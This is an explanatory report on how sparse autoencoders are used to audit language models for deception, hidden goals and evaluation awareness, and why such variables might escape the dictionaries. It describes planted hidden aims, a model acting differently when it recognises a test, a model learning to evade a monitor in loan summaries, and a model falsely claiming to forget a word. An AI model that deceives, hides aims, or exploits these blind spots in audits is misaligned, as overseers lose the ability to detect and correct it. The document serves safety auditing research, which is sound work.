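# Could deception, goals or situational awareness sit in the part of a language model that sparse dictionaries leave unexplained?

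## How sparse dictionaries are used to audit a language model

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers can record all of these numbers, but few mean anything on their own. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which interpretability researchers began using widely in 2023, partly solves this problem. It is a small second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a short list of active components, many of which a person can describe in a few words. AI developers have started to use these descriptions in safety audits. Auditors look for components connected with deception, hidden aims or awareness of being tested, and check when they become active.

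A sparse dictionary's components don't capture all of a model's internal state, and some components are active on so much text that nobody has settled what they represent. It is an open question whether the uncaptured part or these components could contain computation that matters for safety.

### Activations, neurons and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation, written x, and typically has thousands of entries. Later layers can access what earlier layers computed at that position only through x, so x is a natural place to inspect.

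The simplest way to inspect a model would be to examine each neuron, a single unit in a layer that outputs one number. This works poorly because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that networks represent more features than they have dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). A feature is a variable that the model represents, such as whether a text is in French, and on this account it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If there are more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading along one direction also picks up interference from the features whose directions overlap with it.

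Superposition works only if most features are inactive most of the time. Suppose a single number represents two features, one of which pushes it up and the other down. When both are active they partly cancel, and the number is ambiguous. If each is rare, they almost never coincide, so the sign shows which one is present. For two features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues report that a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. Methods for undoing superposition therefore rely on features being rare, and they work less well for a feature that is active on much of the text.

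### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE, also called a dictionary, consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies σ, a function that sets negative or weak values to zero. The result, f(x), has many more entries than x, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is a latent, whose value is its strength on that token and whose direction is the matching column of W_dec. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by strength, to give x̂, the rebuilt activation. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

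Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise an average over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction, the penalty favors using few latents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The penalty is commonly the sum of the latents' strengths. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, multiplied each strength by the length of the latent's direction, because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k strongest latents on each token, a design called TopK. Neither objective measures whether the latents are meaningful. Researchers hope that an accurate description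 that uses few latents will also be readable, and often it is, but Templeton and colleagues call the objective only a proxy for what they want.

Two numbers summarise how a dictionary performs. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the dictionary's error with that of a trivial guess which always predicts the mean activation, x̄:

fraction of variance unexplained = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

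The unexplained fraction of variance is zero when a dictionary rebuilds the activations perfectly, and one when it does no better than always predicting their mean. The largest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, though about 65% of them never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance, so the unexplained fraction was at most 0.35.

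Variance measures size, so the unexplained third of the variance need not be a third of what the model computes. A small shift in the activation can determine what the model does next, while a large component can have no effect. Gao and colleagues likewise caution that an autoencoder with some reconstruction error may fail to capture the features most relevant to behaviour.

The latents in a newly trained dictionary have no labels, so researchers usually give another language model the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and ask for a short description. Templeton and colleagues checked several such descriptions by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each latent fitted its label. Strong activations nearly always fitted, and weak ones did so less often. They found it harder to check the converse, whether a latent fires reliably whenever its concept is present.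 An auditor needs to know both, because a latent labelled "deception" might fire only on deceptive text but fail to fire on most of it.

Many papers call latents "features", but an audit needs to distinguish the two because the model may represent something for which no latent exists. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The other boroughs may still be represented in the rebuilt activations, since several broader latents can jointly pick out one place, but searching the labels for their names would not have found them.

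### A feature audit, step by step

*Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own objectives, describes an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden misaligned aims. A feature audit is an alignment audit that relies on labelled latents. Anthropic tried using SAE latents in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the model's safety report, describes a procedure in enough detail to follow.

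The auditor first needs a dictionary and a set of transcripts. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and took transcripts at intervals during post-training, when a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. The auditor runs each transcript through the model, records the activations at the chosen layer and encodes them with the SAE to get the strength of each latent on every token.

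Nobody can read millions of latents. One way to narrow them down is to start from a concept. Anthropic chose a list of concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and evaluation awareness (a model's representation that it is being tested), and used pairs of contrasting texts to find matching latents. It took each latent's maximum strength on each transcript and flagged the transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the latent had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. This kind of threshold detects unusually high values, so the pipeline would flag little if a variable stayed at about the same level in every transcript, including those in the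 calibration set.

Latents can also be ranked by their influence on the output. The auditor chooses two candidate next tokens and takes the difference m between the scores that the model gives them. The attribution of latent i is then approximately

f_i(x) · (∇m · d_i)

where d_i is the latent's direction and ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the activation. It estimates how much m would change if the latent were switched off. The choice of ranking matters a good deal. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for California, a necessary step towards "Sacramento", was only the 97th most active across the prompt. Of the ten most active latents, three were among the ten with the largest measured effect on the answer; of the ten with the highest attribution, eight were. They describe the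 example as somewhat cherry-picked, and a auditor who ranks by strength alone could easily pass over the latents that do the work.

The auditor now reads the top-ranked labels and the texts behind them, and forms a suspicion. A label describes only what a latent responds to, so the auditor has to test the latent's causal effect. The auditor can ablate the latent by removing its contribution from the activation, then run the remaining layers and measure the change in output. The auditor can also steer the model by adding to the activation along the latent's direction, or by holding the latent at a chosen strength. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for secrecy at five times its observed maximum, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

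In such tests, Templeton and colleagues usually had to push latents outside their normal range to get interesting results. Those results show what a latent can do, but they are weaker evidence of what it does at ordinary strength. The sign of the effect can also be misleading. In one Mythos Preview transcript where the model was searching for credentials, Anthropic found that amplifying a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" and suppressing it both reduced the searching. Amplifying it made the model refuse more often, while suppressing it meant the model no longer considered the idea.

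Steering in the Claude 3 Sonnet study also left the reconstruction error unchanged. The researchers split each activation into the reconstruction and the error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back. This isolates the effect of changing that latent, but a successful test gives no information about what the error contains.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of the whole sequence. The researchers trained small add-on sets of weights for two models, a Mistral and a Qwen, to give each a hidden aim: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemaic epicycles, or slipping in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They subtracted a pre-built dictionary's reconstruction from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. They then ranked the new SAE's latents by how differently they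 activated on transcripts with the hidden aim and on control transcripts. Among the high-ranking latents were some for which the texts that activated them most strongly named the aim outright, such as phrases about the dessert brand. When the researchers suppressed the top six directions during generation, expression of the aims fell from 1.000 to 0.000, averaged over the three aims and both models.

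The result is directly relevant to the worry about what dictionaries leave unexplained, because readable traces of the aims were present in what the pre-built dictionary had failed to reconstruct. But the conditions were favorable, since the researchers had planted the aims themselves and could compare transcripts that displayed them with transcripts that did not. An auditor of a new model may not have such transcripts to compare.

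A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one named property from activations, such as whether a statement is a lie. It can use the whole activation, including whatever a dictionary leaves out, but researchers must name the property in advance and find examples of it. An SAE learns its directions from unlabelled text, so it might reveal a concern that nobody had thought to look for. *Spilling the Beans* also notes that a probe can help to determine whether a model has a misaligned objective, but does not show what that objective is.

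### The worry as an argument

Templeton and colleagues did find latents for deception, power-seeking and treachery in Claude 3 Sonnet, while warning against reading much into their mere existence. The worry here concerns the opposite result, an audit in which no suspicious latent turns up. It runs as follows:

1. The dictionary leaves part of the activation unreconstructed or unexplained.
2. The model uses that part.
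3. Variables for deception, goals or situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether it is under test) could be coded there.
4. The audit reads only labelled latents.

So a clean audit is weak evidence of safety.

The unexplained residue consists of the reconstruction error and the dense latents that have no accepted explanation. A latent's density is the share of tokens, in a stated body of text, on which it is active, and latents with a density above 10% are called dense. The unexplained ones help to rebuild the activation, but an auditor learns little from their vague labels.

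The argument is only that a deceptive aim could sit in a model's residue. It is no reason to think that any particular model has one, and someone could accept all four premises while believing that every model now in use is honest. But if the argument is right, auditors can't conclude that a model contains nothing suspicious just because they found no suspicious latent.

Each premise can fail without the others. If better dictionaries shrank the residue to almost nothing, or researchers explained what was in it, the argument would have no basis. That has not happened in the dictionaries described so far. A large residue would still be harmless if later layers didn't use it. But when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent dictionary, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining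 compute. Something in the discarded part was therefore helping with prediction, though a drop in general prediction does not identify what it was.

The model might use the residue heavily, for grammar or for tracking position, and still represent deception in ordinary sparse latents. The third premise also has to be stronger than its wording suggests, because the audit misses a variable in the residue only if no labelled latent carries a usable copy of it. If a model represented "this is a test" in both places, an auditor would see it in the labels.

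The fourth premise depends on what auditors choose to do, which has already changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a white-box review (one that examines internals as well as behaviour) that used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words. This tool does not need a list of labelled latents, so the argument as stated above does not apply to it. However, Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card that an earlier tool of the same general kind may make up details that the activations do not contain.

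## Ways a variable can escape a sparse dictionary

The worry as stated treats everything that the labels leave unexplained as one residue. But a variable can be missing from the labels for at least five different reasons, and the remedies differ:

- It is a rare feature, and the dictionary has no latent for it yet.
- It is weak and graded, meaning that it takes a range of values instead of switching on and off, and training leaves it in the reconstruction error.
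- It never changes, so the decoder's constant vector, b_dec, absorbs it. It then appears in neither the latents nor the error.
- A latent tracks it, but fires on so many tokens that nobody can give the latent a useful label.
- A latent tracks it, or part of it, under a wrong or incomplete label.

Weak graded variables, constants and dense latents all involve dense structure, meaning variables that are active on much of the text. Missing latents and bad labels also affect ordinary sparse features. Researchers might fix those problems with a larger dictionary or more careful labelling, without learning anything about dense structure.

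### Rare features that have no latent

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so some features have to go without. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, worked out which ones. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up a few features from a very large stock. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features less common than the m-th. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers every feature for which

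p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. Common features therefore come first, and rarer ones follow as the dictionary grows. The guarantee expands slowly. If the share of the i-th most common feature falls in proportion to 1/i², a dictionary needs about 100 times as many latents to extend the guarantee to 10 times as many features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than the guarantee covers.

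Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, training dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, and more common features were more likely to persist. This supports the predicted order, but embedding models produce one vector for a whole text, whereas an auditor usually works with one activation per token. The theory also assumes that features are sparse, so it doesn't cover dense ones.

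The order in which features get latents depends on how common they are in the dictionary's training text, not on their importance for safety. If that text contains few cases of a model deceiving a user, the dictionary may learn a latent for them very late. One remedy is to train on text where the feature is common. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, so the choice of text matters considerably. It could also explain why the pre-built dictionary in *Reference Feature Atlases* left traces of the planted aims unreconstructed, since its training text would not have mentioned an invented dessert brand.

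### What "dense" does and does not mean

Being dense is easy to confuse with being distributed, multi-dimensional or nonlinear, but a variable can have any of these properties without being dense.

A variable is distributed if its direction spreads over many neurons. Most features, including rare ones, are probably like this, and SAEs were designed to handle it. A variable can also be distributed over several latents, as some London boroughs may be in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

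A multi-dimensional variable needs more than one direction. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents learn to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent fires on one arc, and together they cover the circle. An auditor reading the labels would find a set of narrow latents and might not realise that they belong to a single variable. The paper also warns that an SAE may cover a shape this way at the expense of rarer features, which would make the shortage of latents worse.

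A variable is nonlinear if a linear map can't read it properly. Suppose an activation contains two independent quantities, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the variable is whether their signs agree. Every weighted sum of them is uncorrelated with their agreement. A dictionary could reconstruct both quantities perfectly and still have no latent for whether they agree.

A linear probe trained on labelled examples can often easily detect a dense variable that has a single direction. A sparse dictionary may still omit the variable because of how its training objective weighs accuracy against sparsity.

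### How the sparsity penalty treats dense variables

The following idealised calculation is original to this report. Suppose each variable has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the encoder always finds the code that minimises the loss, which is the squared error plus a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. The variables then don't interact, so we can consider them one at a time.

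Take an on/off variable. It adds a vector of length a to the activation on a share p of tokens, and adds nothing on the rest. The dictionary has three options:

1. Use no latent. The best constant is the average, so the bias contributes ap along this direction. The remaining error is a²p(1 − p), which is the variable's variance.
2. Use a latent that fires when the variable is on. The error falls to zero, and the average penalty is λp.
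3. Use a latent that fires when the variable is off. The bias supplies the full strength a on every token, and the latent subtracts it where necessary. The error is again zero, and the average penalty is λ(1 − p).

The cheaper latent costs λ·min(p, 1 − p). Adding it lowers the loss when a²p(1 − p) exceeds this cost, which simplifies to

a² > λ / max(p, 1 − p)

For a very rare variable, the threshold is about λ. It rises to 2λ at p = 0.5, then falls back towards λ as the variable becomes more common, because coding the "off" state then incurs little sparsity penalty. Frequency therefore at most doubles the squared strength a variable needs, except at p = 1. A variable that is always on has no variance, so the bias absorbs it however strong it is.

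Being weak matters much more. In terms of variance, the same condition is that a variable's variance must exceed λ·min(p, 1 − p). If two variables contribute equally to the total variance of the activations, one that concentrates its variance on a few tokens can meet this condition when one that spreads it over all tokens does not.

If λ = 1, a sparse dictionary can treat two variables very differently even when both have a variance of 0.1. Suppose the first is on for 1% of tokens. Its a² is then about 10, well above the threshold of about 1.01, so a latent captures it completely. Suppose the second is graded and follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Latents can't have negative strengths, so coding this variable takes an antipodal pair, two latents that point in opposite directions. Activating one of them is worthwhile only when the square of the variable's value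 exceeds 1. The tokens where this happens make up about 0.16% of the total and hold about 2% of the variance, so the other 98% stays in the reconstruction error.

The table adds three more cases under the same assumptions.

| Variable (λ = 1) | Variance | Tokens on which a latent fires | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off, on for 1% of tokens | 0.1 | 1% | 100% |
| On/off, on for 50% of tokens | 0.1 | None | 0% |
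| On/off, on for 99% of tokens | 0.1 | 1% (coding "off") | 100% |
| Graded, Gaussian | 0.1 | 0.16% | About 2% |
| Graded, Gaussian | 1 | 32% (16% for each of the pair) | About 80% |

An on/off variable can therefore also end up entirely in the error if it is weak on each token and on about half the time. The weak Gaussian variable is nonzero on practically every token, but any latents it gets would fire extremely rarely, and their labels would describe only its most extreme values. An auditor who looked for dense variables by searching for dense latents would miss it.

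Such a variable might not get even those two latents. The pair lowers the average loss by only 0.0003, compared with 0.09 for the single latent that codes the rare variable, so a dictionary with a limited number of latents would reach a lower loss by using them elsewhere.

Real dictionaries depart from these assumptions because their directions overlap and the encoder has to choose its code in a single pass. Many SAEs also penalise how strongly latents activate instead of how many are active. A TopK dictionary has no λ, but it has an implicit threshold, because it keeps a latent on a token only if that latent is stronger than one that would otherwise take its place.

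### What an optimal dictionary can leave in the error

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches similar conclusions in a more general setting, for dictionaries trained with the common L1 penalty, which penalizes summed strengths. He too assumes an ideal encoder, but he doesn't assume that directions are at right angles or that the data really consist of sparse features.

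For activations with only one dimension, he proves that an optimal dictionary never needs more than two latents, and that if it needs two, they point in opposite directions. When the penalty is small, the bias of a very wide dictionary is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. If a variable is on for most tokens, this point is its "on" value, and a single latent codes the tokens where it is off. This agrees with the calculation above.

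His λ also creates a region in which nothing is coded, though it is a length and the λ above is a squared length. Even with unlimited latents, none fires for an activation within a distance λ of the bias. For activations further away, a latent does fire, but its strength is too low by λ, and the missing amount stays in the error. An L1 penalty can therefore leave part of a variable uncoded even on tokens where its latent fires.

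Widening a dictionary can reduce its error without revealing the weak variables. In Dorrell's analysis, a wide enough dictionary has a latent for every distinct ray of data from the bias, and no error is longer than λ. Each such latent describes a particular kind of activation, and its label may omit all the weak variables that contributed to that activation. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide TopK dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything while revealing no structure. When they fitted curves to the error of real dictionaries, including a term for error that more latents would not remove improved the fit substantially.

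Dorrell also asks which variables a dictionary can stably leave out, in the sense that no small change to the existing latents would reduce the loss. Let u be the direction of a missing variable, s its value relative to its average, and σ² its variance. For a latent with direction w, the condition is

−cos(w, u) lies within (λ/σ²) × [smallest s, largest s]

where the smallest and largest values are taken over the tokens on which that latent is off. The condition is easy to meet if s varies widely in both directions whether or not any particular latent is active. A graded variable that fluctuates regardless of the topic of the text would fit this description. A higher λ makes the condition looser, and so does making the variable weaker, because σ² shrinks faster than the range does.

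Some variables can't stay in the error. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". The "labrador" variable is at its minimum whenever the "dog" latent is off, so it doesn't meet the condition for staying in the error unless the two directions overlap by exactly the right amount. Training therefore mixes some of the "labrador" direction into the "dog" latent. A missing special case of an existing latent thus tends to become a labelling problem, because part of it ends up in a latent labelled as the general case, whereas a weak variable that is independent of the latents can stay in the error indefinitely.

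These conditions are necessary for an optimum but don't guarantee one, and they show only that a variable could remain in the error. Dorrell checked them on SAEs for GPT-2 small. He calculated the minimum penalty strength needed for the condition on errors to hold, then divided it by the strength used in training, so the condition holds when the ratio is at most 1. The ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 on web text like the training data and on Wikipedia in English, German and French. On code it was between 1.0 and 1.9, mostly because of indentation patterns that the dictionary had not learned to represent. A dictionary with negligible error on its training text may therefore leave useful structure in its error on an audit's transcripts.

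### Constants and dense latents

If the variable is constant across the training text, the dictionary can reconstruct it without using any latent. The decoder adds the same bias to every reconstruction, and that bias includes the constant, so the constant leaves no error. It doesn't affect the fraction of variance unexplained either, because that metric compares the error with a baseline that always predicts the mean, which also includes the constant. Researchers can inspect the bias, but it combines every constant in the training text into one vector, and they can't separate them using that vector alone.

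The dictionary's bias can account for a variable only while the variable stays constant. If the variable had one value throughout the dictionary's training text but has another in some of the auditor's transcripts, the bias is wrong for those transcripts, and the difference has to appear in the error or in latents whose directions overlap with the variable's. An auditor who can find or create such a contrast has a chance of detecting the variable, although the latents' labels may not describe it.

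A dictionary can capture a strong graded variable in latents that are hard to describe. The Gaussian variable with a variance of 1 gets two dense latents, each firing on about 16% of tokens. Real dictionaries also contain dense latents, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that several studies found latents active on more than 10%, or even more than 50%, of tokens. Labels are usually based on strongly activating texts, which show only one end of a graded variable's range.

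Automatic scores can make dense latents look better understood than they are. Gao and colleagues tested how well simple token patterns predict when a latent fires, and found dense latents trivial to explain by this measure. The measure ignored how strongly a latent fired, so a pattern that matches almost every token scores well on a latent that fires on almost every token. A good score for such a pattern does not mean that anyone understands what the latent tracks.

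Whether a latent counts as dense also depends on the text. One latent that Dorrell examined responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", and was active very widely on French Wikipedia. An auditor should therefore measure density on the transcripts being audited as well as on the dictionary's training text.

### Wrong and partial labels

A variable can also escape an audit even when the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One dictionary had a latent that seemed to fire on words starting with S. It classified them fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A linear probe could still detect from the activation that "short" starts with S, and the model could spell the word.

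The missing information was in another latent, which fired on variants of "short". Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues ablated this latent, the model's ability to name the first letter dropped sharply. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect.

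A variable can escape a sparse dictionary through feature absorption, which occurs when one variable implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Coding the two separately takes two active latents on every occurrence of "short". If the latent for "short" also carries the direction for "starts with S", it gives the same reconstruction alone, and the sparsity penalty on each of those tokens falls by λ, the penalty per active latent. The latent for "starts with S" then doesn't activate on "short", even though the word starts with S.

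To check this explanation, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. After the researchers changed the data so that one feature fired only alongside another, absorption appeared between those two and the other features were unaffected. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested on real models. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent clearly takes over. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) added ways to detect partial absorption and absorption shared between several latents.

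The same mechanism could affect concepts that matter for safety. Suppose a dictionary had one latent for "deception" and another for "falsified accounts". The "deception" latent might not activate on falsified accounts, so an auditor who searched only for that label would miss them. The information would still be in the labelled latents, but under a label the auditor hadn't searched for. Chanin and colleagues say this kind of gap would be serious for deceptive behaviour.

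Absorption may also affect dense variables. The general variable is always at least as common as the specific one, and Chanin and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity pressure leads an SAE to absorb fairly dense variables, such as spelling, into sparser latents. A dense variable might then be spread across many latents, each labeled as something else.

Labels can go wrong in simpler ways. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier automatic method gave a high score to a label claiming that it fired on every "stop". Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe composite latents, where a dictionary uses one latent for "red triangle" because coding "red" and "triangle" separately would take two. A label that is accurate on one kind of text may also fail on another.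 Dorrell found a latent that fired on islands and beaches in web text and on nested indentation in Python code.

Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries will eliminate absorption. Chanin and colleagues found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries, and concluded that adjusting size or sparsity is unlikely to be enough. Dorrell's theory supports this conclusion, since under an L1 penalty an optimal dictionary cannot normally contain both a general latent and a latent for one of its special cases. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their experiments, a latent for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew but recovered at the largest sizes, and the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active latents.

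Differences in training objectives may explain much of this disagreement. When every active latent is penalized, absorption always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues used TopK dictionaries, which don't reward using fewer latents than the limit, so absorption helps less when the limit is high. If this is right, absorption results partly from how sparse researchers choose to make a dictionary. However, Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK dictionaries, and allowing unlimited active latents would sacrifice the short descriptions that make a dictionary readable.

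Matryoshka dictionaries nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and their training objective requires each one to reconstruct the activation by itself, which forces the earliest latents to stay general. Martin-Linares and Ling report that this training substantially reduces absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but that some latents remain redundant, composite or hard to interpret.

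## Whether deception, goals and situational awareness would be dense

Sparse dictionaries have trouble with weak, graded and constant variables. How much this matters for safety depends on whether deception, goals and situational awareness are variables of these kinds. Each term covers several different things, some of which are much more likely to be dense than others.

### Concepts, acts and dispositions

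Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome, so an honest mistake doesn't count. A goal here is an outcome that a model steers towards in many different circumstances. Within situational awareness, auditors worry most about evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

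Each of the three can take the form of a concept in the text, of something the model is doing or registering at that moment, or of a standing disposition:

| | Concept in the text | Act or current state | Standing disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The text is a story about lying | The model is misleading the user now | The model would mislead a user if that served some end |
| Goals | The text describes someone's ambition | The model is choosing this step because it serves an aim | The model would pursue the aim in many settings |
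| Situational awareness | The text discusses how developers test AI | The model registers that this conversation looks like a test | The model tends to notice signs of testing and act on them |

Any model that predicts human writing well needs concepts of deception, goals and situational awareness, so finding them tells an auditor very little. The auditor wants to know what the model does and what it is disposed to do. Dispositions are especially hard to detect, because a model can have one while nothing active inside it corresponds to it. For example, a model that would lie under pressure may represent nothing about lying during a relaxed conversation.

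Role-play falls somewhere between the concept of deception and the act of deceiving. Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a dishonest character to play, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such a model is trying to deceive anyone or only following instructions within a fiction.

### The safety-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that fire when people write about betrayal or concealment, even though no AI is deceiving its user. They describe one latent as representing treacherous turns. The texts that activate it most strongly include a complaint about companies that change their behaviour once an acquisition is complete, and a warning that prosecutors can break their word after a confession. A latent for biding one's time fires on characters who wait years for revenge, and one for secrecy fires on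 talk of black-ops teams and secret court orders.

Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They expected to find latents for deception because the model's training text contains many stories of betrayal. An honest model and a dishonest one would both have them. They think it is more useful to ask when the latents activate, though the answer can also be ambiguous. For example, a latent for dangerous AI might activate during a response explaining that the model was trained to be harmless.

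They also examined a case where the model actually told a user something untrue. When asked to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which a transformer can't do while the word remains in its context. Among the latents active just before the reply, they found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they held it at twice its observed maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Holding a latent for openness and honesty at a high value also produced an accurate answer.

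An auditor who searched only for labels about lying could have missed the conflict latent. But it isn't clear that the reply was strategic deception, because the model may have had no representation of whether it could forget, and may simply have produced the compliant reply that usually follows such a request. Steering can't resolve this, since it shows only what effects a latent can have.

### Why deception could be sparse

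Acts of deception seem well suited to a sparse dictionary. Most replies contain no attempt to mislead, and those that do require the model to represent specific content, such as what is true and what the listener is meant to believe instead. A variable for this should switch on around the relevant tokens and switch off afterwards.

Suppose a model misleads its user in one conversation out of 100, and the variable is active on 5% of the tokens in that conversation. The variable's density over all conversations is then 0.05%. Even if an auditor collected only deceptive conversations, the density would be 5%, still below the 10% threshold for a dense latent.

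Sustained concealment is a harder case because an agent that hides a mistake during a long task must avoid revealing it at every step. This suggests a variable that stays active on every token. But a transformer can use a variable throughout a conversation without keeping it active the whole time, because its attention layers let each token draw on information stored at earlier positions. The model could record once that it should not mention the mistake, and retrieve this only when it writes a sentence where the mistake might come up.

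Some deceptive behaviour may involve no variable for deception. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage. The next is conditioned deception, a reflex like an opossum playing dead. Complex deception, which they want to detect, occurs when an agent acts because of the effect it expects to have on someone else's beliefs, as when a poker player bluffs.

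Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model made each decision from the summary. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely. In that case, a dictionary could have good latents for nationality and critical language but none for deception, because the model would not be representing deception.

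### Why aims and awareness of testing could be dense

An aim or a persona applies across many sentences. A model acting as a patient tutor should still act as one 20 messages later, and a model that has the goal of avoiding retraining has a reason to consider that goal whenever it chooses what to do. Awareness of being tested could last just as long. If a model infers that the company in its instructions is fictional, that conclusion applies to the rest of the episode.

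Awareness of testing could also vary by degree, because many clues are weak and they accumulate. An implausible email address might make a test seem slightly more likely, and a convincing error message might make it seem less likely. A variable that tracked this probability would have some value in every conversation, including ordinary ones. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes a class of dense latents tied to context binding, so there is some precedent for dictionaries capturing contextual information in latents that fire frequently.

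Attention weakens this argument as well. If a model has classified a conversation as a test, it could store that result at a few token positions and retrieve it through attention when needed. The number of tokens over which something stays true is therefore only an upper limit on the number where a variable for it has to be active.

### How density depends on the text

Suppose a variable for "this is a test" is active on every token of test transcripts and nowhere else, and that such transcripts make up 0.1% of the dictionary's training text. The variable counts as sparse in that text because its density is 0.1%, but its density is 100% in an audit that uses only test transcripts.

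The table shows the effect of raising the share of test transcripts in the training text. It assumes the same idealised dictionary as the earlier calculation, which has a latent for an on/off variable when the variable's squared strength exceeds λ / max(p, 1 − p). The last column assumes a billion tokens of training text and transcripts of 2,000 tokens each.

| Share of test transcripts | Density of "this is a test" | Squared strength needed for a latent | Number of test transcripts |
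|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.001λ | 500 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.11λ | 50,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 2λ | 250,000 |
| 100% | 100% | No strength is enough | 500,000 |

If a variable is on for 0.1% of tokens, the sparsity penalty is hardly an obstacle. The risk is that the dictionary has too little data, though a million tokens seems like plenty. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million latents in use, so a variable that is on for one token in 1,000 would be very common by this standard.

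But they were counting words such as the names of chemical elements, which appear in many different contexts. The million tokens here come from just 500 transcripts, and anything else the transcripts share, perhaps a layout or a style of instruction, is present on the same tokens. Unless the training text also includes ordinary transcripts with these properties, the dictionary can't separate them from the test itself, and may assign them all to one latent with a label about formatting.

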